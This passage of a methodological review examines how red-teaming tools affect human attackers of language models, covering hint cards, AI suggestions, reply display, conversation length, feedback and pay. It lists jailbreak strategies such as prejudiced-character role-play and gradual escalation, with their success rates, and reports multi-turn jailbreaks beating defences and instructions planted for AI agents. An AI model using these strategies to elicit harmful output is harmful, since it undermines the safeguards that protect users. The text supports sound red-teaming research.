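Crowdworkers who write questions for tests of language models are a closer comparison to red-teamers than survey respondents, who only have to choose or name something. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined the instructions for 14 such tests. They identified the most common word pattern in each set of example questions, such as opening with "how long", and counted how often the workers' own questions followed it. On average, the pattern appeared in 73% of the examples and about 60% of the workers' questions.

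These averages are weaker evidence than they look, because some of the patterns are common ways to start a question in English. In one reading test, 14% of the examples contained "what" followed by a verb such as "is" or "did", compared with about 40% of the workers' questions. The workers' higher share looks more like normal English than copying. The researchers reply that tests of similar skills had different dominant patterns, each of which matched the test's own examples. This is a fair point, but it doesn't show how much of each pattern is due to the examples.

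They also tested this directly in a small experiment. They asked graduate students in language processing to write questions from the instructions for two of the tests, with or without the examples, and collected answers from ten people.

| | With examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about how long events last: share with the dominant pattern | 68% | 38% |
| Number of different patterns | 4 | 10 |
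| Questions about what a phrase refers to: share with the dominant pattern | 32% | 8% |
| Number of different patterns | 5 | 9 |

Without examples, 38% of the questions about duration still began with "how long", compared with 68% with examples. The examples therefore seem to account for roughly 30 percentage points, and the rest seems to reflect how people normally ask about time. Ten people is a very small sample, and Parmar and colleagues report no significance test. But the effect has the same direction in both tasks, and the participants were specialists, who might have been expected to resist it better than paid crowdworkers.

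Psychologists had described this kind of copying long before and called it *design fixation*. In a 1991 study, David Jansson and Steven Smith gave engineers design problems, sometimes with an example solution. Engineers who saw the example tended to copy its features, including its flaws. If this carries over to red-teaming, people who see an example attack may copy its weaknesses too.

Adding more examples may not help. In five of the 14 tests, the dominant pattern was more common in workers' writing than in the examples, and most of those five tests had more examples than average. Parmar and colleagues recommend varied examples instead. One of their proposals is to keep a growing pool of them and show each worker a different random sample. They didn't test this, but it would be easy to add to a red-teaming tool, and copying would then lead different people to write different things.

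Copying also affects how developers can use the results. On a test about American football and other subjects that require arithmetic, a model trained only on questions with the dominant pattern scored 75.7 out of 100 on test questions of the same kind and 31.8 on the rest. This gap was the largest among the seven tests examined, and training on all the workers' questions removed it. Averaged over all seven tests, small models trained on all the questions did about 7% worse on questions without the pattern than on questions with it, and larger models did 3% worse.

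Developers use red-teaming transcripts both to train a model to resist attacks and to test whether it does. If most of the attacks resemble the tool's examples, the model may learn to resist attacks of that kind and then do well on a test made up of similar ones.

### A hint card with six strategies

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail how human red-teamers used a set of hints. The participants were 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, who are commonly stereotyped as less able than people from prestigious universities in the capital. Each spent 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot of their choice, in most cases ChatGPT, to express this stereotype.

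Before the task, a 20-minute training session explained AI bias, red-teaming and the use of the hint card. The card described six types of attack and gave templates with blanks for participants to fill in. The researchers made the templates optional and drew their examples from unrelated subjects, because they didn't want to bias people towards particular attacks. The six types were:

- asking the model to play a prejudiced character;
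- asking for a scene in which discrimination takes place;
- asking for a supposedly neutral report of what society thinks;
- stating a prejudice as fact and inviting the model to agree;
- supplying a context in which the request seems acceptable;
- asking for biased content indirectly, for example as a revision of earlier text.

Participants made 82 attempts and rated 52 of their own attempts as successful, 16 as unsuccessful and 14 as too ambiguous to judge. When the researchers sorted the attempts by strategy, they dropped the last type on the card and added a new one, in which participants pushed the model towards harsher language as the conversation went on. Many attempts combined strategies, so the counts below add up to more than 82.

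| Strategy | Attempts | People who used it | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudiced character | 37 | 17 | 26 | 70.3% |
| Agreement with a prejudice | 25 | 14 | 17 | 68.0% |
| Report of what society thinks | 16 | 10 | 7 | 43.8% |
| Scene of discrimination | 11 | 10 | 9 | 81.8% |
| Harsher language | 9 | 7 | 9 | 100% |
| Acceptable context | 6 | 5 | 6 | 100% |

Role-play was the first strategy on the card. Participants used it in 45% of their attempts, and 17 of the 20 tried it at least once. Most of them kept the templates open in another window, and one described going back to the card repeatedly at the start. The card may have caused this pattern, but these observations don't establish that it did.

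The study can't show this, because everybody had the card and there was no similar group without it for comparison. Role-play was already a familiar way of attacking chatbots. Anthropic's researchers had thought of it by 2022, and one participant in the Korean study ignored the templates and looked up attack techniques in academic papers. Without the card, perhaps 17 out of 20 people would still have tried role-play, or perhaps only five. The researchers also didn't vary the order of the strategies, so we can't tell whether listing role-play first made people more likely to try it.

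The researchers also used the card's categories as the starting point for sorting the attempts. Someone who had never seen the card might still write prompts that fit one of its broad types, so a good match between the card and the attempts is partly a result of the method of analysis. The new category and the one that disappeared at least show that the match wasn't complete.

The success rates are also a poor guide to which strategy works best. For six successes in six attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 100% if the attempts were independent, and that range includes the rate for role-play. Pushing for harsher language probably succeeded every time because people mostly do it after the model has started to cooperate. Participants also chose their own chatbots, so some of the differences between strategies could be due to differences between models.

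Some participants filled in the templates with discrimination that they had experienced, witnessed or feared. One, who had worked as a private tutor, had heard that parents in a certain area wanted only tutors from prestigious universities, and built an attack around a parent talking about such a tutor after an interview. So the card may have narrowed the choice of method while leaving the content fairly open. A list of example topics could well narrow the content and leave the method open.

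Kim and colleagues report that participants also reused their own attacks, often keeping a framework that had worked and changing only the character or the setting. One person used role-play in five of eight attacks, casting the model as an interviewer, then a member of an online community, then someone's partner on a blind date. A participant's first success thus works rather like an example, though it differs from person to person. If the card influences which attack people try first, its effect could last for the rest of the session.

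Several participants found the templates too generic. They said that attacks on this stereotype, or prompts that had worked for other participants, would have been more useful. Such prompts would probably have led to more successes. Judging by the experiment on question writing, they would probably also have made the attempts more similar.

### Suggestions that have already fooled the model

A larger experiment, on a task related to red-teaming, did include groups without help. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers to read a Wikipedia passage, write five questions about it and mark the answers in the text. In most versions of the task, workers earned a bonus for each question that a question-answering model got wrong. The task is less open-ended than red-teaming and doesn't involve harm, but workers also look for inputs that make a model fail.

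The researchers randomly assigned workers to one of twenty versions. In most versions, workers could press a button to get a question from a second AI model, then accept, change or ignore it. The versions differed in the data used to train this assistant and in whether the software showed the questions to which the assistant assigned the highest probability, those the target model was least confident about, or those it scored worst on. Some versions also suggested an answer. Separate workers checked that the questions were valid, and the researchers kept 2,000 valid questions from each version.

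Seven of the twenty versions show the main results. The last column gives the median working time for each valid question that fooled the target.

| Suggestions | Bonus for fooling the target | Seconds per question | Questions that fooled the target | Minutes per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 57.2 | 0.63% | 192 |
| Most likely questions | No | 37.5 | 0.62% | 145 |
| Questions the target did worst on | No | 55.6 | 4.02% | 29 |
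| None | Yes | 61.5 | 1.86% | 81 |
| Most likely questions | Yes | 54.2 | 3.09% | 41 |
| Questions the target did worst on | Yes | 63.9 | 6.30% | 21 |
| The same, with suggested answers | Yes | 44.2 | 9.46% | 11 |

(In the last three rows, the assistant had learned from questions that people wrote to fool earlier models. In the second and third, it had learned from ordinary ones.)

The most striking comparison is between the third and fourth rows. Workers in the third row had no reason to fool the target, but they saw suggestions the software had picked because the target did badly on them. They fooled it more than twice as often as workers who were trying to but had no suggestions. When the software picked suggestions for being likely instead, it saved workers time but didn't change how often the target failed. How a tool selects its suggestions therefore matters more than whether it offers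 them.

The tool made workers about five times as likely to find a failure in the last row as in the fourth, since the target model was the same and people were randomly assigned. Other workers checked the questions, so the failures in the last row are real. But the higher rate doesn't mean the target was weaker, and an organisation that compared it with the rate from an unassisted exercise would wrongly conclude that it was. The workers were also acting more like reviewers, as Bartolo and colleagues acknowledge for the versions with suggested answers.

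Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the Korean study, but excluding participants may have biased the comparison. Of the 1,931 participants, 1,559 contributed to the final data. The researchers discarded the work of people who wrote too many invalid questions. If some versions of the task led to more exclusions than others, the remaining groups would differ, though that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of this size.

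It is harder to say whether the suggestions widened the search. The paper treats the rate of fooling the target as a sign of diversity, but workers could get a high rate by finding the same weakness repeatedly. A better clue is how new models trained on the questions from each version performed on twelve other question-answering datasets. If the suggestions had led workers to explore more widely, one might expect these models to cope better with unfamiliar questions.

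A model trained on questions that workers wrote without assistance, while trying to fool the target model, scored 58.8 on average. All fifteen versions that added suggestions to the same task produced lower scores, between 54.5 and 58.4. On two tests of particularly hard questions, the best assisted versions beat the unassisted one by about 6 and 4 points. Those tests came from the same source as the training data for some of the assistants, so these gains could be another form of copying.

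This evidence of narrowing is suggestive at best, because the differences are small and the comparison is indirect. The differences shrank further when the researchers mixed in 2,000 ordinary questions, and two of the fifteen assisted versions then did better. But there is no sign that the fivefold increase in successes brought a comparable increase in coverage.

### Suggestions as a source of other ideas

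People sometimes use suggestions without accepting them as written. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) built an interface in which a red-teamer describes a *persona*, a real or imagined person with a certain background. An AI model then rewrites a set of starting prompts as that person might phrase them. The red-teamer can edit the rewritten prompts or revise the persona. For people who feel stuck, the interface also offers ideas for changing a prompt.

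Eleven people who evaluate or red-team AI systems in industry tried it while thinking aloud. All said some of the rewritten prompts surprised them and went in directions they would not have considered, even though they had written the personas themselves. Several used the suggestions as starting points for other ideas. One participant saw a suggestion based on the persona's technical skill and thought instead of a character who lacked technical support and was in a hurry, which worked. Another compared using the suggestions to brainstorming cocktail ideas with an AI, with no obligation to follow any of them.

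Deng and colleagues conclude that designers should treat suggestions as provocations rather than prescriptions and aim for ideas that are plausible but unexpected. This fits what participants said about getting out of a rut. But the conclusion is based on participants' own impressions of what they would have thought of alone, which people may not judge well. Participants also had no version of the persona tool without suggestions for comparison.

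The order of the sessions also makes it hard to compare participants' work with the persona tool to their earlier work. Everybody spent about ten minutes editing prompts by hand, then about ten minutes with a tool that rewrites prompts according to fixed categories of risk and attack, then about half an hour with the persona tool. By the third session, they had practiced for about twenty minutes and seen a catalogue of attack styles. Any improvement could come from the practice, the catalogue, the longer session or the personas. Tiredness could also have made their results worse. The researchers acknowledge that order and tool are confounded, and say that a proper test would vary the order or give different tools to different people.

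Participants who made more edits to the rewritten prompts had more successful attacks (*r* = .79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (*r* = −.68). The researchers infer that continuing to work on a prompt is more productive than writing another persona.

This advice is plausible, but the figures give it little support. With 11 people, the 95% confidence intervals run from .35 to .94 for the first correlation and from −.91 to −.14 for the second. The paper illustrates the contrast with a participant who wrote the most personas, made three edits and had no successes, but elsewhere it describes the same participant editing a prompt in response to a suggestion and getting past the model's safeguards. This discrepancy may have an innocent explanation, such as a different way of counting, but with so few people a single miscounted success could change the result noticeably.

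Even if the numbers are right, they have other possible explanations. Each edit gives a person another chance to succeed, so people who make more edits will tend to have more successes even if their success rate is no higher. Time spent writing personas can't be spent editing, so the two correlations may largely reflect the same difference in how people used their time. Success could also affect how people work, since they have a reason to keep refining prompts that start to work and to try a new persona when they get nowhere.

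The paper's simulation with AI attackers gives separate evidence about the diversity of prompts. The baseline was an automated method that rewrites prompts by risk category and attack style, and the researchers added personas to it in different ways. They tested the resulting prompts on six target models and measured diversity by how few words the prompts shared.

| Personas added to the automated method | Attack success rate | Diversity score |
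|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| One fixed expert, a historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| New experts generated for the prompts | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| New ordinary users generated for the prompts | 16.0% | 0.670 |

Generating new ideas gave slightly more variety than repeating one good idea, but somewhat fewer successes. The diversity score measures vocabulary, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean the attacks covered more kinds of harm. An AI attacker also follows the persona it gets, whereas the practitioners often used theirs as a starting point for something else.

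In *From Seed to Harvest* (2025), Jessica Quaye and colleagues took prompts that people had written to get harmful pictures from image generators and had an AI model expand them into a larger and more culturally varied set. The number of different places mentioned rose from 58 to 535, while the prompts' success rate stayed similar. A larger set will naturally mention more places, but Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly the prompts were spread across places, also rose from 5.28 to 7.48, which is equivalent to going from about 39 equally common places to about 180. The method preserved the human attack patterns, so it added new settings for known attacks more than new kinds of attack.

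This may be a general limit on what AI suggestions can add. One practitioner in the persona study said most of the rewritten prompts sounded like an outsider describing a group. The Korean participants were writing about their own group, and one said that someone who hasn't experienced the stereotype can't ask the deeper questions.

### When help narrows the search and when it widens it

Some of the disagreement between these results disappears once we distinguish how many kinds of harm each red-teamer tries from how many the whole group covers. Suppose that twenty red-teamers can each think of two kinds of harm unaided, and that between them they think of twelve. They then get a card listing four kinds, and everyone tries only those four. Each person now tries more kinds of harm than before, and may well say that the card opened up new directions, but the group covers four kinds instead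 of twelve. Interviews with red-teamers therefore can't settle whether a hint card improves coverage.

The same card could widen the search if it listed four topics that none of the twenty would have thought of, provided that people still had time for their own ideas. Schuman and Scott's experiment suggests that listing a topic has the most effect when people would otherwise overlook it, and that organisers shouldn't expect people to add what the list omits. Organisers would do better to leave off the obvious topics and give different red-teamers different lists. Coverage would then depend on the whole pool of suggestions rather than the few that fit on one screen.

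Timing probably matters as well. A person who sees an example before starting has nothing of their own to compare it with, whereas the practitioners who found suggestions most useful were already repeating themselves. An organiser could ask for a few unaided attempts first and then show the suggestions, which would also leave a record of what each person tried without help. None of these studies compared this order with the reverse, and beginners may get discouraged. Most of the Korean participants had prompts fail and conversations stall early on, even with the hint card in front of them.

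Finally, if software picks suggestions because they have already worked, red-teamers will record more failures, but many will be variations on ones the organisers could have found on their own. This is useful for showing that a known weakness persists, or for collecting training data cheaply. To find unknown weaknesses, it would make more sense to pick suggestions from areas with few attempts so far, even though the attack success rate would probably fall.

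## Model replies, conversation length and live feedback

Hint cards and suggestions influence red-teamers before they send a message. Once the target model replies, what appears on the screen limits which failures they can report and is usually their best clue about what to try next.

### How many replies the screen shows

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same message can get a harmless reply one time and a harmful one the next. Ganguli and colleagues expected their two-reply screen to speed up the search for vulnerabilities by a factor of two. If each reply has an independent chance *p* of being a failure, the chance of at least one failure in a pair is:

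**1 − (1 − p)²**

When *p* is .05, this comes to .0975, nearly double *p*. When *p* is .5, it comes to .75, only 1.5 times *p*, because a quarter of the pairs contain two failures and the second failure adds nothing.

The gain is smaller if failures tend to come in pairs, which is likely because both replies answer the same message. Suppose nine in ten messages never cause a failure and the tenth does so half the time. A single reply still fails 5% of the time, but a pair contains a failure 7.5% of the time, instead of the 9.75% expected if the replies failed independently. If every message either always or never causes a failure, the second reply doesn't help. An organisation that switches from one reply to two will therefore probably record more failures from the same model, but it can't calculate how many more from the average failure rate.

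A system can also generate many replies and show only those that a scoring model rates best, like the Anthropic models that showed workers the two least harmful of sixteen. If the scoring model ranked replies perfectly, a failure would appear on the screen only when at least fifteen of the sixteen were failures. For independent replies, the chance of that is:

**16p¹⁵(1 − p) + p¹⁶**

| Chance that a single reply is a failure | At least one failure in two random replies | At least one failure in the two least harmful of sixteen |
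|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.75% | practically 0 |
| 50% | 75% | 0.03% |
| 80% | 96% | 14% |
| 90% | 99% | 51% |

Both screens show two replies, but at *p* = .5 a failure is about 2,900 times as likely to appear on the first. The real difference would be smaller, because no scoring model ranks perfectly and failures cluster on certain messages. If one message in twenty always causes a failure and the others never do, all sixteen replies to that message are failures and the filter can't hide them. Such a filter therefore removes occasional failures but leaves those that happen almost every time.

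The filtered models were the hardest to attack by the workers' own ratings, although some harmful replies still got through. Ganguli and colleagues thought these models tended to be harmless by being evasive. The automated harmlessness score also favoured them, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers used the same scoring model to pick and grade the replies.

Such a filter is part of the target model if users will get it too, and otherwise part of the tool. Anthropic was testing it as a safety measure, so it made sense to include it in red-teaming. But if a developer filtered replies during red-teaming and then released the model without the filter, the low failure count would badly understate how often the released model fails.

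*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists three ways to give red-teamers access to a model: direct access for people who want to test by running code, the product that the company intends to release, and special platforms that can display several replies side by side. The product comes closest to what users will experience. Displaying replies side by side makes testing easier and helps red-teamers find failures, but the resulting count overstates how often a user who gets one reply would encounter them.

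### Choosing the worse reply

Ganguli and colleagues didn't test how having to pick the more harmful reply affected workers, so what follows is inference. Workers have to read both replies to compare them, which probably makes subtle failures easier to notice. But comparing replies also draws attention to how they differ. If both contain the same wrong medical claim and one is slightly ruder, a worker may choose based on tone and miss the error.

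Workers had to choose a reply even when both were harmless, so a choice doesn't show that the model failed. A mildly rude reply may also seem worse beside a polite one than it would alone, which could inflate the worker's rating at the end of the conversation.

The choice can also affect the next turn. If the conversation continues from the reply the worker picked, each choice moves it a little further towards harm, and the model's next reply depends on everything before it. Someone who typed the same messages but got a random reply from each pair would follow the same path through three turns only one time in eight. This steering helps red-teamers reach failures deep in a conversation, but by the fourth turn the model is often in a situation that most people typing those messages wouldn't reach.

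### Single prompts and longer conversations

Some tools accept one prompt and record one reply (single-turn), while others let the red-teamer continue the conversation (multi-turn). Of the 22 red-teaming researchers interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, 19 focused on single-turn interactions. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports single-turn and multi-turn tests of harmful requests separately.

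The best-known evidence that longer conversations matter comes from Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. They asked experienced red-teamers to use an ordinary chat window to elicit 240 harmful behaviours from four models with special defences against misuse. The behaviours came from HarmBench, a public test set. Each person had up to 30 minutes per behaviour. If the first person's attempt fell short, a second could try without seeing it, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected an apparent success. A reviewer and an AI judge both had to accept the final result.

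The researchers compared these results with those of six single-turn automated attacks. In the last column, a behaviour counts as a success if any of the six attacks elicited it.

| Defence | Human conversations | Best automated attack | Any of the six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |

People succeeded 70.4% of the time against the fourth model, which was proprietary. Its developers had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks, but under different conditions.

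These defences are now old, and the comparison did not isolate the effect of conversation length. The people had several turns, but they also had professional experience and half an hour each, and sometimes a colleague made a second attempt. The second attempt alone could raise the success rate substantially. If two people each have an independent 30% chance of success, at least one will succeed 51% of the time, which is about the human rate against RR. Li and colleagues warn against treating the figures as a one-to-one comparison or as proof that human red-teaming is superior.

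They also report that about 92% of the successful conversations on HarmBench took more than one turn. The extra turns may not have been necessary, because people whose first message failed may simply have typed a different one in the same window. The other 8% show that people could succeed with one message at least that often among the successful conversations. If that share was the same for every model, people succeeded in a single turn on about 4% of the behaviours with RR and 6% with LAT, close to the best automated attack in each case. People would presumably have done better if they had been limited to one message and had planned for it. Li and colleagues leave that experiment to future work.

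Time and expertise also mattered. In a second test, the red-teamers tried to recover biological knowledge that researchers had tried to remove from a model. They struggled to succeed within 30 minutes because they had no technical background in biosecurity. The researchers removed the time limit, let the red-teamers choose which questions to attack, and ended the test after a total of 240 hours of work. The red-teamers still succeeded less often than on HarmBench.

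Simulations with AI attackers can hold skill constant, because the same program can send one message or several. In *AutoAdv* (2025), an AI attacker succeeded 35% of the time with a single turn and 86% of the time with five. The increase could come largely from having more tries, since five independent attempts that each succeed 35% of the time would succeed at least once in 88% of cases. Repeated attempts at the same request aren't independent, because some requests are harder than others, so five fresh starts would probably succeed less than 88% of the time. Building up a conversation may therefore have some effect of its own, but the two published figures aren't enough to determine its size.

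*MultiBreak* (2026) also found that multi-turn conversations exposed more failures than single prompts with the same harmful aims. However, the single prompts came from a separate attack program, so the difference could again be due to the quality of the attacks as well as the number of turns.

A more careful experiment by Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, shows how much conversation limits can matter. They ran five multi-turn methods against GPT-5 and three older models, using 159 behaviours from HarmBench. Each method ran first with its original settings and up to 50 exchanges with the target, then with at most ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts after a failure.

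On GPT-5, the tighter limits lowered the success rates of three methods by 20 to 35 percentage points, while the other two changed by less than six points. Under the original settings, the most successful method reached 81.1% and the least successful 24.1%. With the tighter limits, and with three AI judges required to agree on each success, the method that had been most successful fell to 11.3%, below the 18.3% of the method that had been least successful. A tool's limits can change which attacks look strongest as well as how many succeed.

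This suggests that red-teaming tools should record restarts and retries as well as turns. If a tool has a button that opens a fresh conversation, red-teamers can try a new approach after a refusal. In a tool without one, the refusal stays in the model's context, so the two tools test different things even if both allow ten messages.

An experiment could separate these effects by randomly assigning human red-teamers of similar experience either to continue one conversation or to start a new one after every reply, with the same time and number of messages. Any difference in success would come from the conversation itself. Longer conversations probably help people find failures, but none of these studies ran such an experiment, so nobody can say by how much.

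### Writing questions with a model to fool

A red-teamer can also use each reply to plan the next attempt. Some tools show more than the reply. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), seven experts tried to plant instructions in material that an AI agent would read while doing a task. After each attempt, they saw the agent's response and the names and details of the software functions it had called. They submitted 2,894 attacks in 144 hours, roughly one every three minutes, and 386 worked against at least one model. All seven got this feedback, so the study can't show how much it helped or which attacks it led them to try.

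Better evidence comes from people who write questions for question-answering models. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned crowdworkers to three groups. All three groups read short Wikipedia passages, wrote five questions about each and marked the answers. One group tried to fool a model called BERT, another tried to fool one called ELECTRA, and the third had no model to fool. In all, 741 people wrote more than 150,000 questions.

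The researchers compared three sets of questions about the same passages. The first contained only questions written against BERT that it got wrong. The second was a random sample of the questions workers wrote against BERT, whether or not it got them wrong. The third came from the group that had no model. The sets differed in the first words of their questions, based on 1,130 questions from each.

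| First word | No model | Trying to fool BERT, random sample | Questions that fooled BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | 416 | 492 | 587 |
| Who | 220 | 182 | 159 |
| When | 148 | 103 | 50 |

Questions beginning with "when" fell by about two thirds between the first column and the last. A little under half of that drop appears in the random sample, which suggests that workers wrote fewer such questions when they were trying to fool BERT. The rest comes from keeping only the questions that BERT got wrong. In the five-factor model, the first part is a change in *a* and the second reflects differences in *p*. The split is rough because the random sample came from passages where BERT had failed at least once, so it includes some of the successful questions.

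Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT was good at questions about dates and people, and that workers noticed this and switched to other kinds of questions. That is plausible, and questions about dates also became less common in the group working against ELECTRA. But workers in both groups also earned 15 cents for every question that fooled the model, on top of the 75 cents that everyone got for five questions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing a model's answers from the effect of being paid to beat it.

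The researchers trained new models on each set of questions and tested them on twelve other question-answering datasets to find out which set was most useful. The table gives the average share of answers that exactly matched the correct one, calculated from the published scores. RoBERTa is a later model based on BERT.

| Training questions | New BERT model | New RoBERTa model |
|---|---|---|
| No model to fool | 33.2% | 43.9% |
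| Trying to fool BERT, random sample | 30.2% | 42.6% |
| Questions that fooled BERT | 23.4% | 38.0% |

Training on the successful questions improved results on similar questions. On three test sets that people had written to fool models, RoBERTa scored 6 to 9 points higher than it did after training on ordinary questions. On most of the twelve other datasets, though, training on ordinary questions worked better. The main exception was DROP, whose questions people had also written to fool a model.

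Most of the loss came from discarding questions that failed to fool BERT. This matters for red-teaming because organisations often keep transcripts of successful attacks and pay less attention to failed ones. Failed attempts show what people tried, and here they also made the collection more useful for training.

### A stronger or weaker model to beat

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers write questions to fool three models of increasing strength (BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa). Workers kept trying until the model got a question wrong. They succeeded 59.4% of the time against BiDAF, 47.1% against BERT and 44.0% against RoBERTa.

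The model also affected the kinds of questions collected. In samples of 100 questions, 11% of those that beat BiDAF required a comparison, such as which of two things was larger, while only 1% of those that beat BERT and 3% of those that beat RoBERTa did. BiDAF was much worse than the others on a separate test with many comparison questions, so its workers seem to have found and exploited a real weakness. The samples are small, and the paper doesn't describe random assignment of workers to models, but the match with the separate test makes this explanation fairly convincing.

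Workers also saw on-screen advice that the AI was smart and that they should avoid using words from the passage. Their questions shared fewer words with the passages than those in SQuAD, an older dataset written without a model to beat. Bartolo and colleagues treat this mainly as a sign of harder questions, but the advice may explain some of the difference. The smaller differences between the three models are harder to attribute to the advice if all the workers saw it.

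In another experiment, they retrained each model on the same data, changing only the random elements of training. The original models had got every question in their own collections wrong, but the new copies answered between 11% and 20% of them exactly right. Some of the failures were therefore specific to one training run. The researchers suggest having people write questions against several models at once, so that the results depend less on any single copy. In red-teaming, repeating successful attacks on a retrained version would serve a similar purpose.

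A stronger model may also lead to more false reports. The researchers asked three other people to answer each question in the test collections. None of the three could match the writer's answer for 12% of the questions written against BiDAF, 15% of those written against BERT and 17% of those written against RoBERTa. The researchers acknowledge that some of these questions may have been valid but too hard. Still, when real failures are hard to find, people who need one to finish the task have more reason to submit something doubtful. Red-teamers testing a well-defended chatbot may also submit doubtful failures.

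Bartolo and colleagues are more optimistic than Kaushik and colleagues about the value of these questions for training, but both sets of results fit the idea that questions become less typical as people have to search harder for a failure. In Bartolo and colleagues' study, models trained on the questions that beat BiDAF did almost as well on SQuAD as models trained on SQuAD itself, but scores fell when workers had to beat stronger models. Kaushik and colleagues used BERT and ELECTRA, which are closer to the stronger end of that range, and compared the results with those of a randomly assigned group that worked without a model.

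### Showing writers what drove the answer

A tool can also suggest why the model answered as it did. In *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) built one for people who write questions for Quizbowl, a trivia competition in which each question is a paragraph of clues that get easier. As the writer typed, the screen showed the system's top five guesses and the point in the question where it first found the right answer. It also highlighted the words that had most influenced the system, which the writer could then change or remove.

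In one example, the system recognised a question about the composer Brahms from the name of a man who appears in Brahms's Wikipedia article. The writer replaced the name with a description of the man's job, and the system guessed Chopin. In a sample of 100 questions, 38% reworded a familiar clue in this way and 26% used a clue that was new to the systems.

The new questions were still fair to human players, who answered them earlier than ordinary questions and more often correctly (89.7% versus 84.2%). A computer system that had beaten a team of experts on ordinary questions lost to a comparable team on the new ones, 300 to 30.

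Wallace and colleagues collected 807 questions written against a search engine that matched words and 406 written against a neural network. The questions that fooled the search engine also fooled other systems. A third system, which the question writers never saw, answered 54.1% of ordinary questions correctly but only 32.4% of these. The questions written against the neural network were also difficult for other neural networks but had little effect on the search engine. So a display that guides people to one system's weakness may or may not lead them to failures that other systems share, and an organisation can find out only by trying the same attacks on other systems.

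In interviews, several writers said the tool was most useful for revealing overused clues. One had put a detail about Kraków into a question on the Congress of Vienna and didn't know it was a stock clue until the system recognised it. Feedback seems to have given these writers new ideas, but in other cases it didn't help. One writer kept editing the highlighted words, never fooled the neural network, and eventually gave up.

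Every writer had the highlights, so this study can't show what people would have written with only the guesses or with no feedback. The edit logs show people changing the highlighted words and the system then failing, which is better evidence than interviews alone. But the logs can't show which other weaknesses the writers would have looked for without the highlights.

### Searching near a visible weakness

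Feedback gives red-teamers a reason to keep trying the kinds of request that have already worked. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model fails 20% of the time on one kind of request and 5% of the time on another. A red-teamer who splits twenty attempts equally between the two will find 2.5 failures on average and has a 40% chance of finding at least one failure on the second kind. A red-teamer who learns early that the first kind works better and spends eighteen attempts on it will find 3.7 failures on average, but the chance of finding a failure on the second kind drops to about 10%.

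The second red-teamer has a much better attack success rate but worse coverage. Adding more people won't fully solve the coverage problem if everyone sees the same feedback and responds in the same way. The organiser could limit the number of attempts on each kind of failure. Hiding the replies would be a poor solution because people need them to build on a partial success and to notice what went wrong.

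The question-answering experiments support the idea that people learn what a model handles badly and concentrate on it, but they are a poor guide to how strong this effect would be in red-teaming. A question about a passage has a marked answer, so software can show the writer at once whether the model failed. In red-teaming the reply may be ambiguous, and a person who misjudges it will learn the wrong lesson. An automated harm score on the screen would give clearer feedback, but red-teamers might then learn to find whatever the scoring model rates as harmful, whether or not it is.

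The passage also limits what people can ask. A red-teamer with an open-ended goal can move much further from an early success or stay much closer to it, so feedback could have a larger effect. The question-answering model also answered each question separately, whereas a chatbot's earlier replies remain part of the conversation. A chatbot's partial answer therefore gives the red-teamer information and changes how the model is likely to respond next. A tool that lets people rerun a successful message in a new conversation would help to separate these two effects by showing whether the model fails again without the earlier turns.

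## Pay, prizes and scoring rules

Feedback shows red-teamers which attacks work. The reward rule affects whether they gain anything by repeating those attacks, how long they persist, and whether they share what they find with each other. Red-teaming exercises have used very different reward rules, but none of those described here randomly assigned people to different rules, so the best evidence of cause and effect comes from other kinds of paid work.

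### Pay in crowdwork experiments

Winter Mason and Duncan Watts published an early test of pay on Mechanical Turk in 2009. In one experiment, workers put traffic-camera pictures in time order for nothing, 1 cent, 5 cents or 10 cents per set. They found that higher pay led people to do more work, but not better work. They attributed this to anchoring, because better-paid workers also thought their work was worth more and so were no more motivated than the others. In a second experiment, with word puzzles, a quota that paid only for complete puzzles produced better work for less money than a piece rate that paid for each word.

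*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) reached a different conclusion about the level of pay. The researchers offered 1,000 workers 50 cents each to proofread an article with 20 planted spelling mistakes. After accepting the task, some workers learned that they could earn another dollar by finding 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. Some got the extra dollar unconditionally, and the rest got no bonus. The researchers also told half of the workers that finding a single mistake would guarantee their basic pay.

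Among workers without that guarantee, the conditional and unconditional dollar each raised the average number of mistakes found by 1.3, but the conditional version cost 97 cents per worker instead of $1.50. Among workers with no bonus, the guarantee lowered the average by 1.5. Ho and colleagues infer that workers treat even flat pay as partly dependent on performance, because the requester can reject their work, and that higher pay therefore gives them more to lose. They suggest that Mason and Watts's study showed no such effect because its instructions made it clearer what work was acceptable.

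In another experiment, workers judged whether pairs of pictures were identical. Those who could earn a $1 bonus for getting 80% right did better than those guaranteed the same total pay, so here the accuracy requirement itself helped.

The size and terms of a bonus also mattered. In proofreading, workers found about 1.4 more mistakes for each extra dollar of bonus, but a 5-cent bonus had little or no effect. Asking for 100% of the mistakes that others found didn't significantly improve results, perhaps because some people gave up. Workers who needed five mistakes for the bonus found 1.9 fewer than workers who needed 25%, although 25% of the 20 mistakes was also five. The workers didn't know the total, so the percentage may have sounded more demanding. A red-team organiser who asks for "at least three failures" might likewise get about three.

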